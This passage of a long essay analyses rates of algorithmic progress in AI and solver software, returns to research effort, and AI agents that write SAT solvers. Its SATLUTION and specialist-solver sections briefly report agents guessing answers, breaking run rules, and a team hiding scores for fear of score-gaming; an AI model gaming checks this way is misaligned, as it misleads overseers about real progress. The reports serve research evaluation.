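The ranges don't all mean the same thing, and the last two rest partly on personal judgment. The price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions provides a separate check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, this price fell 3.2-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining. An improvement of several-fold a year is about as precise an estimate as the evidence allows. That would still be much faster than planning solvers or chess engines, which gained about 22 percent a year, unless Whitfill's correction applies in full.

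A gain of tenfold a year would also imply that DeepSeek-V3's software is about a million times more efficient than that of GPT-2, which was released nearly six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that the differences between their algorithms can account for that. Two other explanations are that a few old improvements become more valuable as training runs grow, and that much of the progress is in data.

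### Two changes, magnified by computing power

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which changes had produced the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. In ablation experiments, they first replaced one modern component of a small transformer at a time with an older version, such as the way it represents word order or the rule for adjusting its parameters, and measured how much more training the model then needed. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design, gives 21.7. But the LSTM needed only 7.9 times as much computation as the model with every improvement, because the improvements overlap. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for untested changes, such as better data, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain.

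They then trained each design at a range of sizes and fitted curves of the form

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, 1.9 is the estimated part of the loss that no model can avoid, and C is the training computation. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer improves faster as training computation grows. To reach the same loss, the transformer needs less computation than the LSTM, by a factor that grows roughly as C^0.28 and so nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. On the fitted curves, that factor is about 7 for an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations and over 300 for one trained with 10²².

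A transformer without four later improvements had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. The improvements therefore helped by about the same factor at every size tested.

The other change that depends on scale is in how developers divide extra computation between model size and training text. Advice from 2020 favoured bigger models, so a developer with ten times the computation would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Researchers concluded in 2022 that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Gundlach and his co-authors calculate that this correction produced a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency by 2023, assuming that developers had followed the earlier advice.

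At 2023 computing budgets, the transformer contributes a 352-fold gain, the correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the correction, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total in orders of magnitude. With 10¹⁶ operations, the decade's progress might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that hardware would bring over the same period by doubling every two years.

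As with the maximum subarray problem, the measured gain rises as computers get faster, even if the program doesn't change. In AI, this can make one discovery look like many. Gundlach and his co-authors consider a series of transformers that all share one further improvement, worth a constant factor of two, and are trained with more computation each year. The series improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't improve relative to ordinary transformers.

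### How well the scale finding holds up

The experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ operations, so the results for 2023 require extrapolating by four orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, though the two changes would still account for most of it. The LSTM may also be at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs.

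Statistical studies of existing models don't confirm the effect. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports negligible changes in the exponents when the fits allowed them to vary over time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tests whether extra computation brings a larger benefit in newer models. The estimates all suggest that it does, but none is statistically significant. Neither study is strong evidence against the effect, because the models they compare differ in many other ways. Still, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) overstates the evidence by treating the effect as conclusively established.

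The effect could also be larger than Gundlach and his co-authors think. They count mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain rises with scale. Some changes work in the opposite direction. Filtering out poor training text, for example, helps small models, but one study found that it harms models trained with enough computation.

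Using an earlier version of Gundlach's results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every seven months while training runs were growing, but would have doubled only every thirteen months if they had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The slower rate is about 90 percent a year, but it comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers. Without another change like that, progress at a fixed scale would be far slower.

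It is also uncertain whether the finding extends to reasoning models, which get much of their ability from later training on problems with checkable answers. A model has to solve some of the problems before this training can help, which suggests that the training works poorly on small models. Nobody has measured how its benefit changes with scale.

### Better data

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most algorithmic progress in AI comes from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and increasingly to text that other models generate for training.

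In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea with a design much like a time-leap comparison. They chose a public training recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of the two. With 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data was worth a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe a factor of 3.7.

Multiplying those factors gives 44, but Patel and Han estimate the joint gain at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This overlap, similar to the one in Gundlach's ablations, is a reason to distrust any total calculated by multiplying separate improvements.

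Patel and Han don't conclude that work on algorithms mattered little. Much of it made larger training runs possible, by preventing breakdowns or reducing memory use, and a test on small models doesn't show that benefit. Small models also gain more than large ones from careful filtering of their training text, because they have less capacity to spare for bad text. The tests Patel and Han used were easy and consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions. On the other hand, Epoch AI notes that models improved over a recent year in which training runs hardly grew, an improvement that is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

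### AI beside solvers and ships

| | AI training | Solvers and game programs | Ships, aircraft and bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trial | Hours or days on a few chips, then a large run to confirm | Minutes to weeks on one computer | A full-size product, apart from scale models |
| Speed of copying | Usually months, for rivals with enough chips | A day with open code, up to about two years without | As long as it takes to build another |
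| Physical construction | Chips, data centres and power supplies | Ordinary computers in most cases | The product itself |
| Breadth of task | Many kinds of task with one model | One game or one kind of formal problem | One feature, such as length or speed |
| Dependence on data | Heavy | Slight, except for neural networks | Slight |
| Dependence on large training runs | Heavy | None, except for neural networks | None |
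| Number of researchers | Large teams, growing quickly | Often a handful per program | From two brothers to national programmes |

The first two rows support the comparison with software. An AI researcher can test a change on a small model within days and discard it if it fails, whereas building a longer ship means committing years and a fortune to one design, so progress comes one ship at a time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the amount of computation used to train GPT-2, or to eight modern AI chips.

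But Barnett's count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. An idea that shows its value only in large training runs is much harder to test than a change to a SAT solver, which can simply be timed. Barnett also found that the computing used to develop the more demanding innovations doubles every year.

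Some innovations may be hard to copy even if they aren't secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that they may work only with one company's own combination of models and hardware.

In AI, one general ability score predicts results on many tests fairly well, although Claude models do better on coding and worse on some image tasks than their overall scores suggest. A better way of training can therefore raise most scores at once, much as CPLEX 6.5 improved results across planning problems. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' rate of improvement almost doubled around April 2024. But their method also gave false alarms in 38 percent of simulations with no real change, so the evidence is only suggestive.

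AI developers need training data, a constraint that SAT and MIP developers hardly face. Teaching an AI system a job might require millions of recorded examples, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it.

AI research effort is also growing unusually fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a growth rate of 110 percent a year for the number of software researchers. Many chess engines had one main author for years. So even if AI software improves faster than chess software did, each researcher may be contributing less.

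On balance, older software is the closer analogue for how people find and spread improvements in AI. AI developers, like solver developers, constantly try to improve performance, which makes jumps like those AI Impacts found in ships and bridges less likely. The size of the largest training run is a partial exception because, like the size of a ship, it depends on how much someone is willing to spend.

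### A young field that needs factories

Critics of the comparison argue that solver records come from mature fields, where specialists refine answers to a fixed question. AI is younger, and its largest advances may come from people who reframe the problem. Gundlach's results support this, since the transformer alone accounts for 72 percent of the measured gain, counted in orders of magnitude. Reasoning models are a more recent example. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that they brought about the same improvement as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, although they cost more to run.

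But solver fields had early periods too. SAT solving was reframed in 1996, when the solver GRASP began to learn from dead ends, and Go was reframed by AlphaGo. A forecaster could compare AI with those periods instead of with the competitions that followed, but nobody knows whether AI is still in its early period. Even SAT researchers still disagree about whether their field has had a breakthrough since the early 2000s.

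A different objection is that AI progress needs physical capital. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and would be roughly 3,000 times greater by 2030 if that continued. Each increase requires more chips, buildings and electricity. If many software gains depend on scale, they need this physical capital too. Christiano's distinction between better software and software adapted to bigger computers therefore matters more for AI than for chess.

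The construction may not keep pace. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that AI chips already took up about 15 percent of chip factories' capacity, so their production could double fewer than three times before further growth required new factories. It forecast that growth in training computation would slow by around 2029, and AI progress perhaps two or three years later. Linear programming may offer a precedent, since its software gains slowed at roughly the same time as hardware gains.

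## What more research effort buys

A yearly rate of improvement is hard to interpret without knowing how much work produced it. Suppose two programs each become twice as fast in a year, one with a single author and the other with a team that grew from ten people to a hundred. The second program will probably improve more slowly once its team stops growing, but a reader who saw only its speed record couldn't predict this.

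Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, relate progress to effort with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for whole economies:

growth rate of A = θ A^(−β) E^λ

- A is the efficiency of the software. If a program needs half as much computing as before for the same result, A has doubled.
- E is research effort, such as the number of people working on the problem.
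- λ (lambda) is the benefit of extra effort at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.4, they make progress only 1.3 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. If β is 1, a team of constant size takes twice as long over each doubling of efficiency as over the last.
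- θ (theta) sets the overall pace.

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. If efficiency A and effort E both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side must stay constant, so β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. Each doubling of effort then brings r doublings of efficiency.

### Why the threshold is 1

Now suppose that programs do all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. When the programs become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them, so research effort doubles. The extra effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

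Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, that is about 12 percent longer when r is 0.83 and about 13 percent less when r is 1.2. If the first doubling takes a year, the next nine go like this:

| | r = 0.83 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 13.5 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 19 months | 7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 35 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten together | 18 years | 5.8 years |

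Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain. Even in the slowing case, they take only 18 years, whereas a team of constant size would need over a thousand years. In the accelerating case, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, which is impossible, so r must fall below 1 at some point.

The threshold applies only if A is measured in units such that doubling it doubles the research that the same computers can do. Grace suspected that the choice of units mattered when she recommended measuring progress in the units of the inputs. The value of r alone also doesn't determine the pace, because the change in pace from one doubling to the next depends on the difference between λ and β.

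### Stockfish

The best data come from the chess engine Stockfish. Erdil and his co-authors had 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted the Elo gains into compute savings, counting every 99 points as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that play games to check whether a proposed change makes the engine stronger.

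Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives r = 2.4, but this shortcut can fail badly. A team of constant size still makes some progress, so dividing by its zero growth in effort would make r infinite. Fitting the whole equation to the ups and downs of both series gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is only a little over one standard error away. With those values of λ and β, each doubling under full automation would take about 6 percent longer than the last, an even gentler slowdown than in the table.

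The number of tests is a questionable measure of effort. Tests run on donated computer time, so the count depends on hardware as well as on how many ideas the programmers have, and it leaves out the computing used to train Stockfish's neural networks. People may also run more tests when the engine looks promising, so progress may cause effort as well as result from it. The conversion from Elo to doublings of computing is doubtful too. If a doubling adds fewer points at higher levels of play, as other tests of chess engines suggest, using a fixed 99 points per doubling understates the later gains and probably makes r look too low.

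Models of AI have nevertheless drawn on this one engine. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the Stockfish λ of about 0.4 because the data behind it are by far the best. It multiplies this by 0.35 because labour increases less than proportionally with spending. With the resulting value of 0.14, doubling spending on AI software research would speed up progress by only 10 percent.

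### Four fields with one growth rate each

For four other fields, Erdil and his colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of people who had published papers on the subject. They started with a very broad range of possible values for r, centred on 1, and calculated how much one growth rate narrowed it. The table also gives the growth in the number of authors that their figures imply.

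| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Growth in authors per year | Median r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | about 90% | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | about 60% | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | about 9% | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | about 8% | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

(In reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error, and the efficiency here is the number of trials they need.)

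All four medians are above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the paper, describes none of the results as statistically significant, although the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. But the growth rate for SAT solvers has the weakest support of the four. Erdil and his co-authors inferred it from the time-leap study's conclusion that software had mattered at least as much as hardware, and from the rule of thumb that hardware doubles every two years. Using instead the 19 percent yearly fall in solving times that Grace found would reduce the simple ratio of growth rates from 4.2 to about 2.5.

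The author counts are a problem in every field. The count for computer vision, for example, covers only papers that also involve deep learning, a subject that was tiny in 2012, so the number of authors rose very fast and r came out low. A broader count would have grown more slowly and given a higher r. The figures for vision and reinforcement learning also don't measure the computing power needed to run a program, which determines how many automated researchers a fixed set of computers can support. Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than these four, but still considers an r above 1 very plausible for software.

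### The whole economy, chips and crops

These figures are high compared with those for other research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. They assume that λ is 1 and get a β of 3.4, so r is about 0.3. The published version gives almost the same result, and Erdil and his co-authors get 0.25 from the same data. Seven of the eight estimates for crop yields imply an r between 0.14 and 0.4.

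Computer chips are the exception. Keeping up the doubling of chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so one might expect a very low r. But density has also grown enormously, by about 35 percent a year, while the output of each researcher fell by about 7 percent a year. That makes β only 0.2 and r about 5, higher than any of the medians for software. (The threshold of 1 has no special meaning here, because denser chips don't design their successors.)

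The estimate for the economy is less certain than its long record suggests. Productivity and research effort rose almost in step, so the 67 yearly observations provide only about as much information as three would for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The value of r may also change over time. In Bloom's data, cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then less productive.

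### Newer estimates for AI

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) revisited the question for three subfields of AI. It found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The 90 percent ranges are 0.7–2.1, 0.4–2.7 and 1.1–3.2, so only one excludes 1. Effort is again measured by counting authors, so this is a less independent check than it might appear.

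*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates r at about 1 from company data. AI training becomes roughly three times as efficient each year, and both the staff of the leading companies and the computing available for experiments also roughly triple, so dividing one growth rate by the other gives about 1. The same shortcut overstated r threefold for Stockfish, and the result depends heavily on the estimate of AI progress used. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is 2.1. If Whitfill's correction for selection bias applies in full and efficiency grows by only 13 percent a year, r is 0.1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes.

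That value of 1 also applies only when the number of researchers and the amount of computing increase together. Adding researchers without adding computing would achieve less. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, an input's share of the cost shows how strongly research progress depends on it, and one estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing AI models. On that rough basis, doubling the number of researchers alone would bring only a third of a doubling in efficiency, far below the threshold.

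Chan and colleagues expect that growth in computing power has inflated existing estimates of r in the same way. They also say r could be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, and because a more capable AI might have ideas that no number of mediocre researchers could match. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but considers an r above 1 plausible enough to prepare for. That is a fair reading, though the possible bias from growing computing power seems to me the most serious of these uncertainties.

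### Hanson's puzzle

The estimates based on author counts attribute all software progress to people. But software and hardware have improved at similar rates, and if faster machines helped produce the better software, these estimates of r are too high. For computer vision and linear programming, the simple ratio of growth rates is about 1.5, so it would fall below 1 if hardware caused just over a third of the gain. For SAT solvers, hardware would have to account for more than three-quarters of the gain to bring the ratio below 1.

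On his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson suggested that hardware and algorithms improved at similar rates because faster machines let programmers try more of their ideas. He also considered three other explanations. Digital technologies might simply improve quickly, though he pointed out that many don't. Better programming tools might have helped both fields, but people in those fields seldom give them much credit. Better algorithms might have made each new generation of chips possible, but he had not heard that they did. He later added that hardware might also drive software progress by making machines large enough to run better algorithms that people already know, as happened with the number field sieve.

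Either way, extra researchers would achieve little without extra hardware. Hanson concluded that governments should subsidise hardware research rather than algorithm research, because better algorithms would follow anyway, though slightly later.

Machines had almost stopped getting faster at serial work, where each step has to wait for the one before, but were still improving at parallel work, where many steps run at once. His explanation therefore implied that serial algorithms would improve more slowly from then on, while parallel ones would keep their pace until parallel hardware slowed too.

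Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the evidence is mixed. AI fits the parallel half well, since neural networks run on graphics chips and have improved several-fold a year. Linear programming fits too. Bixby saw little progress in its algorithms after 2004, and the recent revival came from methods designed for graphics chips. But direct comparisons of mixed-integer solvers show no clear slowdown, and Stockfish kept doubling its efficiency about every 18 months, even though neither type of software is well suited to graphics chips.

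Even if Stockfish contradicts the prediction, it may not count against the explanation behind it. Stockfish's search is hard to divide among many processors, but its developers can test hundreds of changes at once on volunteers' computers. If hardware matters because it lets people try more ideas, parallel machines can speed up progress in serial programs too.

Past records can't easily separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of more computing, because the two grew together. In AI, the total stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, close to the growth rates of both staff and efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers,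 twice the computers, or twice as much of both.

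## What changes when AI does the research

Human researchers achieved the rates of progress seen in solvers, chess engines and factoring, and their brains work no faster than they did decades ago. Yudkowsky recalls asking Ray Kurzweil why his graph of computing power stayed on the same line even after a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that such machines were what would keep the line going. Yudkowsky concluded instead that faster engineers should make the line steeper, since chips improve because engineers work on them.

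He compares the mistake to a well-known one in economics. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation low. When the Fed accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the trade-off shifted. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that forecasters should model the causes behind a pattern, because the pattern may not hold if those causes change.

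Robin Hanson objected that it is far too easy to invent underlying causes, and that people should rely on concepts that have already worked in familiar cases. The returns to research effort, r, partly satisfy both men, because r describes a cause and people can estimate it from records. But human researchers produced those records too. Grace had the same worry about her own rates, and hoped that comparing fields with different amounts of effort would be a better guide.

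### More researchers, working faster

Once a company has software that can do research, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. The copies might also think faster than people. Yudkowsky points out that nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and calculates that thinking a million times faster than a human should be physically possible. At that speed, a year of thought takes 31 seconds. He expects extra speed to help more than extra researchers, because a hundred people can't do in one year everything that ten people can do in ten years.

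This argument about physical limits covers only thinking, but researchers also have to wait for experiments. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had AI agents write hundreds of SAT solvers and test them on separate computers. The agents' work took 27 percent of the running time, so even if they had worked infinitely fast, the project would have finished just 1.4 times as quickly. More computers would have shortened the tests, but then the extra speed would have depended on hardware as well as on faster researchers.

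Experiments are a bigger obstacle in AI, where one training run can take months. In their paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider this delay and the cost of the computation needed to test new ideas, and they think researchers could get around both. Better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so each round of research might take less time than the one before.

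That works only if researchers use the savings to finish sooner. They could instead run larger experiments. Barnett found that the computing used for the more demanding AI innovations doubles every year, which suggests that researchers often choose larger experiments.

### Researchers who improve themselves

Human chip designers don't think faster when chips improve, but AI researchers might. Yudkowsky gives a deliberately naive calculation. If researchers who think at a constant speed double the speed of computers every 18 months, researchers who run on those computers would need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third. Infinitely many doublings would take 36 months in total. He doesn't believe this figure, which assumes that research never gets harder and that progress meets no physical limits. But he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if chips became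 much harder to improve just as AI took over the work.

He also describes the opposite case, in which each further gain takes exponentially more work. Suppose a million units of work improve a system by 6 points, ten million by 7 and a hundred million by 8. If the system's 6 points let it do 6 more units of work, the total rises to 1,000,006 units and the improvement to 6.000003 points, so feeding the gains back into research achieves almost nothing. The estimates of r for software fall between these extremes, most of them between about 0.8 and 2, and we can't tell from them whether progress would speed up or slow down.

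Some problems also have limits that even the most intelligent AI can't get past. In the example of a million names in alphabetical order, the better method never needed more than twenty comparisons. Each comparison can at best rule out half of the remaining names, so no method that relies on comparisons can guarantee fewer than twenty.

But such proofs usually apply to one kind of method. Suppose a guest list has many conditions of the form "an odd number of these guests come". CDCL, the method behind modern SAT solvers, can need exponentially many steps to prove that conditions like these contradict one another. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way of solving simultaneous equations, can prove this quickly, though it can't handle most other kinds of condition. A researcher who recognises the pattern can avoid the limit by switching methods. For SAT in general, nobody has proved that a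 fast method is impossible.

### A wide search needs a reliable test

AI researchers are also cheap enough to try ideas that nobody would pay a person to try. Green and colleagues' agents produced more than 5,700 different solvers for about $25,000 in model fees, while the main track of the 2025 SAT competition had 26 entries. Most ideas fail, so a search this wide is useful only if a computer can identify the good results.

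Google's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is the best-known system built around such a test. A person provides a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it and an evaluator, which is another program that scores solutions. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks some of the better programs found so far.
2. A language model rewrites parts of them.
3. The evaluator runs the new versions and scores them.
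4. The best correct versions join the collection.

According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve balances high scores against variety, so its collection doesn't fill up with near-copies of one program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection. The loop also resembles Stockfish's testing network, Fishtest, except that a language model proposes the changes.

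*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that Google has used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in data centres, speed up matrix multiplication and design circuits. Others soon built similar systems. By October 2025 these included the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025), which equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. This is some evidence that the approach works outside Google, although CodeEvolve's developers did not run AlphaEvolve themselves.

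People still do a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts whose effort had moved from writing the program to specifying what counts as a good one. They spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### NVIDIA's SAT agents

AlphaEvolve worked on single files of up to a few hundred lines. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, an NVIDIA system that rewrites whole SAT solvers with tens of thousands of lines. One Claude model plans the changes and another writes the code. The system started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition.

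SAT is well suited to this loop because a computer can check the answers. If a solver finds a solution, a checker tries it in every clause. If the solver reports that there is none, it has to supply a proof, which another program verifies. Each new version of SATLUTION had to compile, handle 115 easy formulas, and then pass these checks on harder problems. Versions that passed then ran on all 400 problems from the 2024 competition, which took about an hour on 800 processor nodes.

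The solver improved quickly in the first five to ten rounds, partly because the agents combined strengths of the original five. Further gains came more slowly. The solver overtook the winner of the 2025 competition on the 2024 problems only at about round 50, and the team stopped after round 70. On the 2025 problems, which the agents had not seen, the best version solved 347, compared with 334 for the competition's winner and 331 for the runner-up.

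The agents needed close supervision. In an early trial without human-written rules, 7 of 20 rounds failed and another 8 made the solver much worse. Some versions stopped early and guessed that a problem had a solution. Even after adding rules, the team hid the competition's official score from the agents until after round 33 because it feared they would find ways to raise the score without improving the solver. People also wrote the evaluator and part of the feedback.

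The claim that SATLUTION beat the 2025 winners rests on NVIDIA's own tests. SATLUTION isn't among the entrants listed in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), where the winner solved 327 problems and the runner-up 321. Both scored slightly higher on NVIDIA's machines but ranked in the same order. Green and colleagues left SATLUTION out of their comparisons because its code is secret.

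Yu and colleagues also describe the 2025 winners as human-designed, which is doubtful for the first-place solver, AE-Kissat-MAB. Green and colleagues report that its developers had used a language model to improve an existing solver. AI had therefore already contributed to a win under official conditions. AE-Kissat-MAB did best on problems that have a solution. Its average time on these was 716 seconds, about half the runner-up's 1,397, with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit. It did not reach the top three on problems without a solution.

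SATLUTION's lead of 13 problems is modest compared with past human progress. On the 2022 problem set, the 2021 winner solved 94 more problems than the 2008 version of MiniSat, a gain of about seven a year. At that rate, gaining 13 problems would take a little under two years. This comparison is rough because SATLUTION's lead is on a different set, which differs in difficulty. Human teams have also made larger jumps. On the 2023 set, that year's winner solved 53 more problems than the 2022 winner did.

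The speed is more impressive. Seventy rounds of testing at an hour each take about three days, though the paper doesn't say how long the whole project took. But repeating those three days wouldn't produce another two years of progress each time, because the gains were already shrinking and the agents had started from the work of five human teams.

### A solver for each kind of problem

Green, who co-wrote the winning solver of 2023, and his co-authors had GPT-5.6 Sol write new solvers from scratch for each of 189 families of SAT problems. The problems in each family came from a common source. Writing solvers for individual families had rarely been practical for human programmers. The agent saw 80 percent of the problems in each family, and the team tested the solvers on the other 20 percent.

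Many of these solvers identify the problem a formula encodes. One family of formulas, for example, encodes whether a given number of rooks can stand on a chessboard without attacking one another. A general solver works only with the clauses and searches through combinations, while a specialised solver detects the chessboard structure, counts the rows and proves that there are too many rooks.

The team compared each specialist with whichever of the last four competition winners did best on that family. Checking the answers makes a considerable difference:

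| | Checking time excluded | Checking time included |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement | 12× | 5× |
| Families on which the specialist won | 64% | 64% |
| Families improved at least 100-fold | 27% | 14% |
| One family with proofs that are slow to check | 917× | 0.28× |

In the last row, the specialist wrote proofs quickly, but they took so long to check that it was slower overall than the general solver.

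Grace's summary gives a rate of 5 to 15 percent a year for the competitions of 2007 to 2011. At that rate, human developers would need about 12 to 33 years for a fivefold gain, or nearly eight years at the faster average rate in her detailed figures. But the specialists' gain is of a different kind, because most of them reject formulas from other families, while human developers improved solvers that have to handle any formula. The average also counts unsolved problems at twice the ten-minute limit, so it isn't a pure measure of speed.

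Writing a specialist solver is cheap. One run cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half. The table reports the best of three solvers from separate runs, so those results cost about $110 per family. A specialist is usually worth writing for someone who has more than about 2,000 problems of the same kind to solve.

Specialist solvers were less successful inside real products. They beat the built-in solvers on new problems in two of the five existing systems tested. Some of the other systems either save time by not requiring proofs or call the solver repeatedly on slightly changed problems, which the specialist solvers couldn't handle.

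Checking answers also caught a mistake that people might otherwise have missed. One specialist program read long lines in pieces of fixed length and dropped any minus sign that fell at the end of a piece, which turned "Ann doesn't come" into "Ann comes". The team also read the records of every run, found seven in which the agent had broken the rules, and repeated those runs. Without such checks, some of the apparent progress would have been false.

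Green and colleagues found no new algorithms in the specialists. The agents had picked suitable methods from the published literature and programmed them efficiently. Rothberg and Gu did something similar for CPLEX 6.5, using decades of unused theory. If agents make this kind of work easy, fields with many unused ideas could progress rapidly until those ideas run out.

The specialists may also have improved general solvers. Green and his co-authors say that a solver built from over a hundred of their prototypes won "the SAT track" of the 2026 competition. They probably mean the ranking for problems with a solution, because they list a different program, satsuma-iter+kissat, as the overall winner. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), an account by a participating research group, also names that program as the main-track winner, with 276 problems solved. By then, the organisers had created separate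 categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which can't win the regular prizes, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*.

### Other solvers, and factoring

In *LLM2SMT* (2026), an agent also wrote an SMT solver without any human code. SMT solvers extend SAT to formulas that include, for example, sums and inequalities. The agent's solver solved nearly as many test problems as two mature ones, though only for one type of formula. Getting it to produce proofs took a lot of human help, and it still fails on some problems.

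*Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) reports a stronger result for formulas with linear inequalities. An agent wrote a solver in about a month, and after automatic tuning it solved more problems than the winner of that category in the 2026 SMT competition. The developers ran the comparison themselves and ran the winner with its default settings. They couldn't rule out that the agent had copied code from existing solvers in its training data.

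Copying would matter for forecasts because an agent that reproduces the best existing solver has caught up with human programmers but hasn't shown that it can surpass them. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) reports a related project in which language models, with repeated human guidance, turned research papers into a working MaxSAT solver, which looks for values that satisfy as many clauses as possible.

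Smaller changes to existing solvers have brought mixed results. AutoSAT, by Sun and others, lets a language model rewrite some of a solver's rules of thumb. It beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems but beat the much newer Kissat on only 4.

The factoring records that AI agents helped set in September 2026 also came from adapting an old method, in that case to new hardware. But Google DeepMind's agents contributed to an algorithmic advance, the attack on batches of RSA keys.

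Most of these gains are between a few percent and about tenfold. Human programmers have produced gains of that size too, as in CPLEX 6.5, and far larger ones when they found a method whose running time grows more slowly with problem size. AI agents have so far done best at combining, adapting and tuning methods people had already published. The results show that this work has become much cheaper and quicker, which could raise the rate of progress for a while even if no AI ever has an original idea. They don't yet show that progress can stay above the human trend for years, because none of the projects has run long enough.

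### AI that speeds up AI research

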